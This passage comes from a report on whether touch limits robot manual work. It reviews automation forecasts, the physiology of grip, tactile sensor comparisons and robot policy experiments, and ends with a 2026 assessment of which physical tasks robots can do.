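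Both paradoxes explain why robots struggled with simple chores, but they have different premises. Polanyi's concerns what people can put into words. If that is the real obstacle, a faster computer will not help until somebody finds the rules or a way to do without them. Moravec's concerns evolution and the amount of computation. If he is right about the obstacle, robots need computers fast enough to carry out the rules, even when the rules are complete.

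Moravec thought the difficulty was temporary. Computing power for a given price was doubling every year, and a millionfold gap would close after twenty doublings. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s. This forecast did well. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card released in 2025 at about $2,000, performs about 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second, which is close to Moravec's figure for the brain. The comparison is loose, because an operation on a graphics card is not quite the same as one of his instructions.

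His forecast for robots was less accurate. He expected the first "universal robots" perhaps by 2010. They would have only 5,000 MIPS of computing power but could be programmed to do almost any simple chore. Ordinary computers passed 5,000 MIPS well before then, but the robots did not appear, so a shortage of computing power was evidently not the only obstacle.

One of his more specific forecasts was a small vacuum cleaner that would learn its way around a home, fit under furniture, and return to a dock to recharge and empty its dust. Shops now sell such machines. He expected later models to have arms for dusting, scrubbing and picking up clutter. These have been much slower to arrive, because taking hold of objects is harder for a robot than finding its way around them.

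### Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks

Frey and Osborne made the best-known forecast of automation a year before Autor's paper. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), they estimated that about 47% of American employment was at high risk of computerisation.

Frey and Osborne no longer assumed that nonroutine tasks were safe from automation. Autor and colleagues had classed driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque as nonroutine, and ten years later computers could do much of both. Frey and Osborne argued that automation was spreading to every nonroutine task for which large amounts of data became available. Engineers can use such data to expose a machine to the many situations it must handle and to measure how well it handles them.

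*The Future of Employment* (2013), one of the most quoted forecasts of automation, does not count judgement among the barriers to automation. It describes jobs that need "subtle judgement" as increasingly open to automation, and treats freedom from human bias as an advantage of machines. It cites a study in which experienced Israeli judges made more generous rulings after a lunch break.

Frey and Osborne named three "engineering bottlenecks" that would still limit what machines could do: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. Long Finance's *Future of Employment Presentation Slides*, from a talk on the study, explain that manipulation is hard largely because perception is hard. They also predict that automated workers will reach warehouses, hospitals and airports long before homes and offices, because machines struggle in disorderly surroundings.

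The probabilities came from a procedure with four steps.

1. Frey and Osborne described 702 occupations by nine O*NET ratings. Three concern perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and work in cramped or awkward positions. Two concern creativity, and four concern dealing with people.
2. Machine-learning researchers at a workshop labelled 70 of the occupations as automatable or not with the leading technology of the time. According to slides from Technequality, a European research project, they labelled only the occupations about which they were most confident.
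3. Frey and Osborne used these 70 examples to train a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical method that bases its estimate for an occupation on the labelled occupations with the most similar ratings.
4. The classifier then gave each of the 702 occupations a probability. A probability of 70% or more counted as high risk.

In a sketch from Osborne's slides, jobs that need more perception and manipulation are expected to have a lower probability of automation. Telemarketers have a high probability, boilermakers a middling one, and surgeons a low one. 80,000 Hours' *Which careers are most likely to be automated?* (2015), a summary for people choosing a career, lists most transport, logistics, office support and factory production jobs as high-risk. Perception and manipulation were the main barriers to automating jobs with a probability between 30% and 70%. The study therefore put much dexterous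 work at moderate risk, whereas the simple argument about touch implies that such work is safe.

These probabilities estimate how the researchers at the workshop would have labelled the other 632 occupations, and do not measure anything a robot did. If those researchers believed that dexterity was hard to automate, the classifier's estimates would reflect that belief. The study is therefore a useful record of what specialists thought in 2013, but it is not independent evidence that dexterity is a barrier.

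The 47% estimate also depends on treating each occupation as a single unit. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, repeated the estimate using a survey in which workers reported what they did. They put 9% of jobs at high risk, both in the United States and on average across 21 countries. People with the same job title do different things, and many workers in supposedly high-risk occupations spend part of their time on tasks that are hard to automate. The new estimate still relied on Frey and Osborne's probabilities to decide which tasks were hard to automate, so the gap between 47% and 9% mostly reflects different assumptions about what jobs contain rather than about what machines can do.

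Both figures are difficult to check against what happened next. Frey and Osborne gave a horizon of "perhaps a decade or two", and they estimated only which jobs machines could take over, without accounting for new jobs that growth might create. Total employment in the United States rose over the following decade, but this does not contradict their estimate, because they had not predicted mass unemployment. In a 2024 essay on generative AI, they argued that software could now do more of the creative and social work done on a screen, and that in-person contact would be harder to replace.

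### Susskind's objection

Frey and Osborne kept the idea that some tasks have features that make them hard for machines. Susskind (2017), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics*, questions how economists had been choosing those features. He gives three examples of tasks that economists described as difficult to automate shortly before a machine did them:

- Autor and colleagues said in 2003 that computers could not readily drive a car, and a type of driverless car appeared two years later.
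- In 2013 Autor and the economist David Dorn said the same of taking orders and waiting at tables. Later that year two American restaurant chains announced 100,000 tablets on which customers could order and pay.
- In 2015 Autor gave the example of identifying a bird from a fleeting glimpse, and an app that identifies birds came out the same year.

The examples are not equally strong. Susskind acknowledges that the early driverless cars had a low level of autonomy. The tablets took orders and payments, but people still had to carry the plates. The bird app works from a still photograph. Even so, the forecasts all erred in the same direction, and Susskind looks for the reason.

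Autor and others had already offered one explanation, that the tasks were more routine than they seemed. People follow rules they cannot state, and machine learning extracts those rules from examples. On this view, the original theory is sound, and technology moves tasks from the nonroutine category to the routine one.

Susskind thinks this explanation is incomplete, because many machines do not follow the hidden human rules. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined up to 200 million positions a second, which no human player does. A system for recognising skin cancer performed as well as dermatologists after training on 129,450 past cases, more than a doctor could review in a lifetime. People use only a few of the rules that would get the job done, so a machine may find others.

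If Susskind is right, the first premise of Polanyi's paradox is false. People still cannot explain how they crack an egg, but that is very little guide to what machines can do. He proposes asking whether a task is "routinisable" rather than whether it is routine for a person. A task is routinisable if somebody can compose a routine that lets a machine do it, by any method.

He adds that tacit tasks may sometimes be easier to automate than other tasks. The AI researcher Andrew Ng suggested in 2016 that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably do it now or will soon. Recognising a face, for example, takes less than a second, even though nobody can explain how they do it.

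Autor and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection in a footnote to their 2003 paper, where they called it a fallacy to assume that a computer must reproduce everything a human worker does. Cash machines took over much of a bank teller's work without being able to check a signature or make conversation. But they did not apply the point to their own list of nonroutine tasks.

The weakness of Susskind's proposal is that "routinisable" comes close to meaning "automatable". Saying that machines will take over the routinisable tasks is not a forecast unless it specifies which tasks those are. His argument removes one reason to believe that touch and judgement will stay human, but it gives no reason to believe that machines will soon have either.

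### Examples that nobody recorded

A defender of the forecast about touch can accept all of this and still reply that a machine that learns from examples needs the examples, even if it doesn't need an explanation of the task. The skin cancer system learned from photographs that doctors had taken and labelled. Translation programs learned from United Nations documents in six languages, as Frey and Osborne point out. In both cases people had created the data for other purposes, so engineers could use it cheaply.

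Touch leaves no such record. When a packer puts a peach in a box, nobody writes down how hard each finger pressed or when the fruit began to slip. A video shows where the hand went but not how much force it used. If progress depends on data, machines should learn to recognise things before they learn to handle them, even if handling is no harder in principle.

This third premise does not depend on whether people can state the rules, and it would still hold with faster computers. It applies differently to touch and judgement, because people have written down an enormous number of decisions, often with their reasons.

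But companies can reduce the lack of data by spending money on sensors in gloves and grippers, and robots can record touch data as they work. Susskind's point applies again, since a robot that can do a task with cameras needs no data about touch.

### Driving in traffic

For many years economists used driving as their standard example of a task machines could not do. In their 2004 book *The New Division of Labor*, Levy and Murnane described a bakery truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic. Because so many things affect the decision, they found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that could reproduce what the driver does (quoted in Susskind).

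Robotaxis from Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, now make such turns routinely. They carry paying passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo has found, in its own published analyses, that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

This is clear evidence that machines can do a task even when people cannot state its rules. Engineers gave the car detailed maps, sensors that cover every direction at once, and software that learns from data, so they did not have to discover how a bakery driver decides when to turn. It is also evidence about Moravec's premise, since driving requires a machine to perceive a busy scene as it changes. Machines have become good at that, as Moravec expected, although it took more than twenty years from the first confident statements that they could not.

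In 2014 Autor argued that Google's car was less flexible than it looked. It compared what its sensors detected with a map that engineers had prepared by hand, and he likened it to "a train running on invisible tracks". If an unexpected detour or a police officer directing traffic meant that the road no longer matched the map, a person had to take over. On this account, the car's success came partly from environmental control, with the digital map doing for the car what an orderly factory does for a robot.

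Complaints from San Francisco give his point some support. In 2023 the city's fire department said driverless cars from Waymo and its rival Cruise had blocked fire engines and driven into emergency scenes. Waymo has also issued several recalls to correct its cars' software.

An emergency scene resembles Autor's example of a police officer directing traffic, because no map made in advance shows what to do there. A car that stops in front of a fire engine may have detected it but not determined that it should move, which would be a failure of judgement more than of perception. Such incidents also fit some researchers' expectation that learning programs would miss rare exceptions. But human drivers also make serious mistakes, and by Waymo's figures its cars are much safer overall than human drivers, despite handling some unusual situations badly.

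Self-driving cars provide almost no evidence about robots' ability to work by touch. A car gets some feedback from the road through its wheels, but driving well mainly means avoiding contact with everything else. Robotaxis show progress in perception and decision-making, so using them to predict that robots will soon fold laundry assumes that progress in handling will follow.

### Forecasts about handling

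As a test, reading handwriting has the same limitation. Machines learned it from samples without anyone stating the rules, which counts against Polanyi's first premise. But a scanner doesn't have to grip the cheque the way a person does. Most of the well-known failures of the older forecasts involve seeing, deciding or processing information.

The forecasts about physical handling have lasted longer. Frey and Osborne's prediction that machines would reach warehouses well before homes has done well so far. They based it on warehouses being more orderly than homes, and Autor gave the same reason for why robots fit windscreens in factories but don't replace windscreens on the street. Both comparisons involve similar amounts of touch but very different amounts of variation. This suggests that some of the difficulty people attribute to touch comes from disorder.

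Warehouse picking is a closer test, because a picker has to take hold of thousands of different objects. Autor wrote in 2014 that no robot could replace human pickers at a workable cost, because the job combined demands for flexibility, object recognition, dexterity and fine motor control. His forecast held for about a decade, but it has begun to fail now that Amazon's Vulcan robot does part of this work. Because he named the four obstacles together, we can't tell from Vulcan's partial success which of them had been holding robots back.

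## What does touch contribute to manual work, and how well can robots feel?

Physiologists can test how much touch contributes to handling objects by numbing people's fingers, and engineers can test it by training the same robot with and without touch sensors. Both kinds of experiment show that touch makes a large difference to some tasks and almost none to others.

### How people control their grip

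Someone picking up a jar has to squeeze hard enough to hold it, but not so hard that the hand tires or the jar breaks. People usually grip with only 10% to 40% more force than the minimum needed to stop the object slipping. They can do this because the hairless skin of each hand contains about 17,000 touch-sensitive nerve fibres, of four types. Estimates for a single fingertip range from about 1,000 to 2,000 fibres.

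| Fibre type and nerve ending | Responds to | Use when lifting a jar |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-adapting type I (Meissner) | Skin changing shape about 5 to 50 times a second, but not steady pressure | Detecting first contact, friction and slip |
| Slow-adapting type I (Merkel) | Steady pressure and slow changes | Sensing how hard the finger presses and the shape under it |
| Fast-adapting type II (Pacinian) | Vibrations of about 40 to 400 a second, even from far away | Detecting when the jar leaves the table or knocks against something |
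| Slow-adapting type II (Ruffini-like) | Steady force and stretching of the skin | Sensing the jar's sideways pull on the skin |

A correction based on touch takes about a tenth of a second to begin, which is too slow to guide every moment of a quick movement. The brain therefore relies largely on predicting what the fingers should feel at each stage of a task, such as when a jar leaves the table. If the expected signal comes early, late or not at all, the brain corrects the movement and changes what it expects next time.

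Physiologists have demonstrated this by giving people objects of unexpected weight. One participant lifted an 800-gram object and then a 200-gram one that seemed the same. The lighter object left the table sooner than predicted, and the Pacinian fibres signalled the early lift-off. The participant's brain cut the lift short, but too late to stop the object rising faster and higher than intended. When a participant expected 400 grams and the object weighed 800, the lift-off signal did not come at the predicted moment, and the fingers slowly increased their force until the object rose.

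People can also detect a slip before they lose their grip, because part of the fingertip's skin starts sliding while the rest still sticks. In the experiments in *Perception of partial slips under tangential loading of the fingertip*, a glass plate moved across people's index fingers while a camera filmed the skin through the glass. Participants felt the plate slipping well before the whole contact area slid, but they could not feel it when friction was low. Delhaye, Jarocka and colleagues (2021), in *High-resolution imaging of skin deformation*, used a similar transparent surface, also recorded from single nerve fibres, and found that fibres of every type responded to slips.

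### What people can do with numb fingers

The best-known demonstration of what touch contributes comes from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, a physiologist at Umeå University in Sweden. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), describes two of its videos, in which the same woman takes a match from a box and lights it. She needs seven seconds with normal fingers and about four times as long with her fingertips anaesthetised. In the second video she repeatedly fails to get a match out of the box, cannot pick up one that has fallen on the table, and fumbles as she turns a match the right way round, even though she can see everything and still has feeling in her muscles and the rest of her hand.

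The videos show only one person, but other experiments found similar effects. Augurelle and colleagues reported in 2003 that seven of ten participants dropped an object while their fingerpads were numb. In a writing task, numbing made people's pen strokes between targets 18% longer, 22% slower and much jerkier. One patient with a severe and lasting loss of touch took about 14 minutes to fit pegs into a grooved board, roughly ten times as long as other people.

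People could still hold a steady pinch just as well when their fingers were numbed. *The effects of digital anaesthesia on predictive grip force* describes two people who moved an object up and down, first with normal fingers and then with numb ones. Both gripped much harder when numb, but they still tightened their grip in time with each change in load. People can also handle stable objects in cold weather or in surgical gloves by gripping harder.

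A person with numb fingers is in some ways like a robot that has cameras and force sensors in its joints but no sensors in its fingertips. The woman in the video eventually lit the match, so she didn't strictly need touch at her fingertips, but without it she was slow and unreliable. Slowness matters under the cost rule because a robot that takes four times as long costs four times as much per match. The comparison is imperfect because the woman had a lifetime of practice with working fingers, which a robot that has never had touch sensors lacks.

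### How robots measure contact

The simplest way to give a robot some sense of contact is to put a force and torque sensor in its wrist. The sensor measures how hard the whole hand pushes and twists in each direction. It wears slowly because it is away from the point of contact, but commercial versions usually cost thousands of dollars. It also combines the forces from all the contacts, so its readings can't show which finger is slipping.

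Sensors on the fingers give more detail. In a resistive sensor, pressure changes how easily electricity flows through a material. A capacitive skin has two conducting layers with a soft insulator between them. Pressure brings the layers closer, which increases the charge they can store. These skins can cover a palm or an arm, although nearby electrical equipment can disturb the readings. In a camera-based sensor, a camera inside the finger films the back of a soft gel or membrane, and software works out the forces from how the surface deforms.

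*TacO* (Zorin, Si and colleagues, 2026) compared six finger sensors, none of them capacitive. The table below shows five of them. Response time is how long a sensor took to reach 90% of its maximum reading.

| Sensor | Points measured | Response time | Price | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force-sensing resistor | 1 | 0.02 seconds | $5 | Cannot locate contact or measure sideways force |
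| FlexiTac (resistive grid) | 384 | 0.17 seconds | $35 | Reading drifts when nothing touches it |
| eFlesh (magnets in soft plastic) | 5 | 0.03 seconds | $35 | Reading drifts |
| Contact microphone | 1 | 0.04 seconds | $27 | Detects vibration only |
| Daimon (camera and membrane) | 76,800 | 0.13 seconds | $965 | Rigid housing limits the shape of the finger |

The camera-based sensor takes readings at far more points than a fingertip has nerve fibres, and the fastest sensors respond well within the tenth of a second that people need to begin a correction. Robots still lag far behind in coverage, because these sensors cover only a patch on the inside of each finger, while people have touch receptors all over their hands.

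Durability is harder to judge. Zorin and colleagues pressed each sensor repeatedly for up to an hour, which is long enough to reveal drift but shows little about how the sensors would hold up over months of packing boxes. In *On the Importance of Tactile Sensing for Imitation Learning*, Funk, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a robot strike matches sleeved in plastic, because bare ones easily tore the gel on its fingers. In *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026) used pads whose baseline readings changed after replacement. A factory would have to allow for that change every time a pad wore out.

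### One grasp, from contact to correction

In one task in *TacO*, a robot had to lift a can that looked the same whether empty or full of marbles. A policy, a trained program that turns sensor readings into movements, controlled the robot.

1. The cameras locate the can, and the policy moves the open gripper around it.
2. The fingers close. The readings from the pads rise, which shows that the fingers have made contact and how hard they are pressing.
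3. The arm begins to lift. A full can drags down on the finger pads more than an empty one does. Some sensors measure this sideways force directly, and a contact microphone picks up the vibration if the can starts to slide.
4. The policy closes the gripper further if the can is heavy.

Policies with touch learned to use different gripper widths for light and heavy cans, while policies with only cameras tended to use a width between the two. With a contact microphone, the robot's success with heavy cans rose from six out of ten to ten out of ten. With the force-sensing resistor, it fell from four out of ten to three, because the can slid off the sensor's slippery surface during the move.

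This robot corrected its grip much more slowly than a person does. Its policy planned 64 small steps at a time and carried out 32 before planning again. At 20 steps a second, the robot moved for 1.6 seconds before new touch readings could affect its movements, compared with about 0.1 seconds for a person. The robot probably succeeded mainly by choosing a suitable grip for the weight, since it could rarely have caught a can that had already begun to slip.

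### The same robot with and without touch

Yang and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute ran the largest of the recent comparisons, with 1,000 trials. People first gave the robot about 200 successful demonstrations of each task. The researchers then trained policies with and without the readings from two FlexiTac pads, keeping the demonstrations and settings the same. These are the results when the robot also had a wrist camera.

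| Task | Trials per policy | Cameras only | Cameras and touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a rigid block | 25 | 60% | 60% |
| Placing a sponge without squashing it | 25 | 76% | 88% |
| Placing a block in a tight space | 30 | 50% | 63% |
| Putting a straw through a cup lid | 60 | 43% | 65% |
| Inserting a plug | 60 | 33% | 50% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 60 | 47% | 65% |
| Taking a marker out of an opaque bag | 60 | 50% | 72% |

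The differences for the blocks and the sponge are small enough to be due to chance. Touch helped more when the robot had to align parts precisely, keep pressing on a surface or reach for something out of sight. It helped with the straw even though the hole was in the cameras' view.

Touch helped much more when the researchers removed the wrist camera and the robot had only its more distant cameras. Touch then raised the success rate from 22% to 82% for retrieving the marker and from 22% to 72% for wiping. A close-up camera evidently supplies some of the same information as touch, but not all of it, because the robot did better on both tasks with touch and no wrist camera than with a wrist camera and no touch. These results come from one robot, one type of sensor and one training run per policy, so the exact percentages could easily differ elsewhere.

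Funk and colleagues found a bigger effect in their match-striking experiment, which used only 20 demonstrations. The robot lit the match in 80% of 30 trials with vision and touch, but in 20% with vision alone. Without touch, it often moved along the striking surface without making contact, or pressed too lightly or too hard. Each trial began with the match already in the gripper, so the robot skipped the step that gave the woman with numb fingers the most trouble, but it still needed touch for the rest. On a whiteboard-erasing task, touch raised the success rate from 13% to 80%.

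In *ContactBench 1.0*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found almost no benefit from touch. They compared each of two camera-only policies with a related policy that uses touch, giving every policy 30 trials on each of four tasks. One pair was π0.5, a large general-purpose policy from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, and FTP-1, which adds touch to π0.5. Each threaded a nut onto a screw in 14 trials. π0.5 tightened a screw with an Allen key in 17 trials, and FTP-1 in only 3. π0.5 plugged in a charger in 6 trials, and FTP-1 in 4. All four policies opened a door almost every time.

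This comparison is less clean than Yang and colleagues' because the policies in each pair differed in design as well as in whether they used touch. Still, the three research groups that tested plug insertion used much the same task. In *TacO*, touch added two to five successes out of ten. It raised the success rate by 17 points in Yang and colleagues' tests with a wrist camera, but gave no useful benefit in Xiang and colleagues' tests. So labelling a task "needing touch" doesn't predict how much a touch sensor will help, because the result also depends on what the robot can see and how its policy uses the sensor's readings.

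Xiang and colleagues did find one advantage of touch when they changed the doorknob. The policies had trained on a knob that opened after a 60-degree turn, and the new knobs looked identical but needed 72 or 80 degrees. One of the touch-using policies, Reactive Diffusion Policy, turned the knob further and succeeded 80% of the time at 72 degrees and 53% at 80. The other three, including FTP-1, turned it about as far as before, and their success rates fell by half at 72 degrees and almost to zero at 80. A test that uses the same objects as the training may therefore understate the value of touch.

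### Brooks's argument that the data are missing

Several companies hope to teach humanoid robots manual skills by recording people at work. Brooks, who has built robots for decades and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, says Figure plans to train its robots on first-person video. He says Tesla has workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts or pick things up. He calls the idea that such robots will match human hands within decades "pure fantasy thinking".

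1. People depend on a rich sense of touch for dexterous work, as the numbed-finger videos show.
2. Machine learning has succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers first put the raw data into a suitable form. For example, they split sound into frequency bands, much as telephone engineers had learned to do.
3. People have long had technology to record, transmit and replay sound, pictures and writing, but have none for touch.
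4. Video of a hand doesn't contain what the hand feels.
5. So robots that train on video will not learn dexterity, however much video they have.

He adds that engineers may be teaching robots the wrong thing. Most robot control policies turn the current sensor readings directly into the next movement, while people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. This fits the evidence that the brain predicts what the fingers will feel at each stage of a task.

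Brooks accepts that some tasks need little touch. He quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, who says a robot can fold towels by pinching and pulling, with a precision of one to three centimetres and no feeling in its fingers. Brooks also mentions his own commercial interest in the debate. His company sells wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why it doesn't build humanoids.

The match experiment supports the claim that video misses the forces involved, since the camera-only robot failed mostly through errors of contact and pressure. The claim about preparing the data is weaker, because Yang and colleagues processed their touch readings simply. They turned each reading into a small grey picture and fed it to a network originally trained on ordinary photographs, the same one that processed the camera images. Touch still improved most of the results, though a method designed for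 touch might work better.

The third step is becoming out of date, because researchers now record touch from people. *Unified Visual-Tactile-Action Modeling from Human Demonstrations for Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a policy trained on both robot demonstrations and recordings of human movement and touch. With 150 robot demonstrations per task and no human recordings, it never succeeded at turning a page, screwing in a light bulb or flipping a switch. With 500 human recordings it succeeded 29% of the time, and with 1,000 it succeeded 84% of the time. The recordings also included movement, so touch was not responsible for the whole gain. In a separate test on five tasks, however, removing touch from the policy cut its success rate from 70% to 26%.

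These results support Brooks's view that touch data matter, but they undermine his timescale. If a thousand recordings can make this much difference, companies that now collect only video could start collecting touch data and benefit from it fairly quickly.

### Can vision, scale or softer fingers replace touch?

Figure and Tesla are betting that enough video will make touch data unnecessary. Video is much easier than touch data to collect in enormous quantities. In a 2019 essay, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that methods that use more computation tend to beat methods built on human knowledge. He was not writing about touch, but his argument supports this kind of bet in general.

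The ContactBench results give this view some support. π0.5, which had trained on a large and varied collection of data before learning the test tasks, tightened 17 of 30 screws without touch sensing. Diffusion Policy, a smaller camera-only policy without that earlier training, tightened none. π0.5 also picked a single utensil out of a full bin 16 times, while Diffusion Policy never did. But π0.5 picked up a thin card only 2 times, compared with 14 for Diffusion Policy, and plugged in the charger only 6 times. It kept pushing when the pins were out of line, and it sometimes stopped too early because the camera view didn't show whether the plug was fully in.

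More demonstrations can also make up for missing touch. Funk and colleagues found that their camera-only policy needed 70 demonstrations to approach what the policy with touch had achieved with 20. Collecting the extra demonstrations may be worthwhile for a company if they cost less than touch sensors. However, the gap between the two policies remained when the researchers switched to thinner matches or a different striking surface.

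Small policies that use touch can compete with much larger policies. *RATE* (2026) describes one with 133 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. It averaged 72% across eight tasks and outscored camera-based policies with 3.3 to 5 billion parameters. The policies also differed in ways other than size and touch, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of touch, but it suggests that, for now, a better source of information can help more than a model 25 times as large.

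A robot may need touch only while it learns. Funk and colleagues trained a policy with touch readings switched off at random half of the time. Afterwards it lit 40% of matches using only its camera, twice as many as a policy trained without touch. *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) applies a similar idea in simulation, and its camera-only policy averaged 77.5% on four tasks. Changes in lighting hardly affected it, but changes to the camera cut the average by 19 points. If this approach works in real factories, a company could buy delicate sensors for a few training robots and leave them off the thousands it puts to work.

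Soft, high-friction fingers can mechanically replace some of what touch sensing does. In *TacO*, camera-only policies lifted the can 81% of the time when the sensor pads on the fingers were soft and grippy, and 62.5% when they were slippery. For inserting a plug, the figures were 25% and 10%. The pads also differed in other ways. Grippy fingers did worse when the robot had to turn a container on a table, because they tended to lift it. Brooks himself gives an example of hardware removing the need for touch. Shippers have adopted soft packaging that suction cups can grab easily, so a warehouse robot can move a parcel without fingers.

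Cameras are least able to replace touch when a robot has to notice that it has failed. In an experiment in *Visible Touch* (2026), a robot had to pick up a transparent tube. When it missed, it tried again if it had touch, but without touch it made no further attempt before time ran out, apparently because its cameras gave no clear sign that the gripper was empty. On tasks with objects that were easier to see, it tried again either way.

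### A missing sensor, missing data or a missing skill?

For work done between two fingertips, a $35 sensor pad is already good enough to improve results substantially. A more expensive sensor doesn't necessarily help more. In *TacO*, touch raised success at turning the container to 80% with the $5 sensor and to 70% with the $965 one. Sensors still limit robots in some places, though they aren't the main limit. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, the gripper sometimes hit the object with its back, which had no sensor to register the collision. The researchers could not test touch at all on the utensil and card tasks because the sensor was too bulky and covered only the fingertip. Where sensors are the limit, progress depends on hardware, which improves gradually and has to be fitted to each machine.

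If the problem is missing data, the experiment with human recordings suggests that companies could solve it fairly quickly by spending money. However, different sensors produce different readings, so data from one robot may be of little use to another. Companies would have to choose a sensor and then pay people to wear it.

The ContactBench results point more towards a missing skill. The people who demonstrated the charger task could not see the pins, so they felt for the holes and adjusted the plug until it went in. The sensors recorded this, but the policies trained on the touch recordings never learned to search for the holes. With the Allen key, these policies did react to touch, but they often stopped turning when the key slipped in the gripper, as if the screw were tight. Each policy had only 100 demonstrations per task, so more data might have fixed some of these failures.

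In Funk and colleagues' tests, success depended heavily on the method. Their own method lit 80% of matches, while Diffusion Policy, trained on the same 20 demonstrations with vision and touch, lit 30%. Their method was also sensitive to timing. When they doubled the number of calculations behind each movement, computing time rose from 28 to 55 milliseconds and success fell to 50%.

On this evidence, robots mainly lack the skill to use touch in fingertip work, and secondly the data to learn it from. Sensors matter more for whole-hand work and for robots that must run for months without repair. Progress in skill is the hardest to forecast, because it depends on research ideas that may come next year or much later. But a better control policy is software, so once someone has developed one, a company can copy it to every robot that already has suitable sensors.

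## Which physical tasks can robots do in 2026, and is touch what separates them?

Autonomous robots that handle objects have reached a few workplaces but mostly remain in the laboratory. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain assessed 14 tasks, of which five were industrial, six were household chores and three involved moving around. For each task they looked at whichever robot did it best, whether a humanoid, an arm on a bench or a drone. They gave the task one of five levels after considering how reliably the robot worked, how fast it was compared with a person, what it cost and how well it managed transfer, which means doing a task with objects or in places it did not train on.

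- **Early research stage:** robots have shown only fragments of the task.
- **Significant limits in lab:** robots have shown individual skills, but under severe constraints.
- **Validated in lab:** robots can do most of the task fairly reliably in a controlled setting.
- **Pilot deployment:** robots do the task in the real world, in a limited area or role.
- **Production deployment:** robots do the task commercially, to the standard the industry expects, and have proved worth the money.

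The evidence for the first three levels comes mainly from demonstrations, most of which are short, heavily edited clips. A company can film many attempts and publish the best one. A pilot is better evidence because the robot has to cope with a real workplace, and production use is better still because customers keep paying for the robot.

### Goods, plugs and furniture

Picking goods of varying weight and fragility is the only handling task robots do at production level. Amazon's Vulcan robot picks items from shelves and puts others away. It works at close to human speed and handles more items than a person over a long period because it takes no breaks. However, its fixed arm can reach only a small area.

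Based on interviews with roboticists, Rivière and Denain estimate that such warehouse robots are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. The production rating is also based on Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot that unloads heavy cardboard boxes from containers. Stretch is on general sale, whereas Vulcan was officially still in beta a year before the assessment. Since Stretch doesn't handle delicate items, the rating may be slightly too high for fragile goods.

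Sorting parcels on a conveyor belt is validated in the lab. A humanoid robot from the company Figure did it for an hour in an unedited video, with a claimed accuracy of 95%. It pushed cardboard boxes along quickly but handled plastic packages more gently, spreading them out so that a scanner could read their barcodes. It was about four times slower than an average worker.

Robots have so far done only parts of the job of connecting the cables inside a desktop computer. In one experiment a robot inserted four types of rigid plug with 100% success, but took 27 seconds per plug. The battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to plug flexible cables into battery packs, and claims 99% reliability at human speed. But the sockets on the battery packs are easy to reach. No robot has attempted the whole job inside a computer case, where space is tight and the robot can't see much.

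Rivière and Denain give the same rating to inserting small objects such as keys, straws and cards. One example is the Physical Intelligence robot that turned a key in a lock. Its success rate averaged about 52% across the set of challenges that included the key. A robot from ByteDance, the company that owns TikTok, succeeds in threading shoelaces through eyelets 83% of the time, but is about five times slower than a person. Neither company has shown its robot handling different locks or shoes.

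Furniture assembly is still in early research. The closest attempt is a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, that holds the planks of a simple IKEA shelf in position. It works with only one type of plank, the last plank needs special handles, and a person drives all the screws.

### Laundry, cooking and getting around

Robots can fold laundry in the lab, and they already fold some of it commercially. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. In a commercial laundry service, the company's robot folded more than 200,000 towels in three months. Mixed clothing is harder. Physical Intelligence reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on items such as jeans, and its robot takes about twenty times as long as a person to fold a T-shirt that is inside out.

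Tidying a bedroom has the same rating. Physical Intelligence trained a robot on data from about 104 homes. The robot can put clothes in baskets and make beds in homes that were not in its training data, though often not at the first attempt. Robots have significant limits when cleaning a kitchen, taking out the rubbish or watering plants.

Cooking is at the early research stage. Robots have grilled meat and made an omelette, but in the most advanced demonstrations people had already peeled and cut the ingredients. Rivière and Denain's definition of the task also included learning a new recipe from a few examples, which no robot had done. Their ratings for household work are consistent with Stanford University's AI Index, which, according to *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026), reports that robots fail at about 88% of household tasks.

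Robots are much better at moving around than at handling things. Wheeled robots deliver restaurant meals in parts of Japan, and autonomous wheelchairs carry passengers between floors at Narita Airport. Rivière and Denain rate both as pilot projects, because the robots stay within small areas or particular buildings. Underwater inspection is already in production, and one commercial submersible works at depths of up to 300 metres without a human pilot. Small errors matter less in navigation than in handling. A robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course without trouble, but a gripper that far off would miss the glass it was reaching for.

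### New results from July to November

Google DeepMind released two generations of robot software after this assessment. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the first, from July. It is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements. It can control a humanoid with five-fingered hands or a pair of arms with two-fingered grippers.

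The grippers did better, succeeding in 89.6% of precise insertions and 74.2% of general pick-and-place tasks, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. The five-fingered hand sealed a ziplock bag 40% of the time and tied a rubbish bag 44% of the time. It succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. Screwing in is probably harder because the hand must first line up the thread, which is already engaged when it unscrews a bulb.

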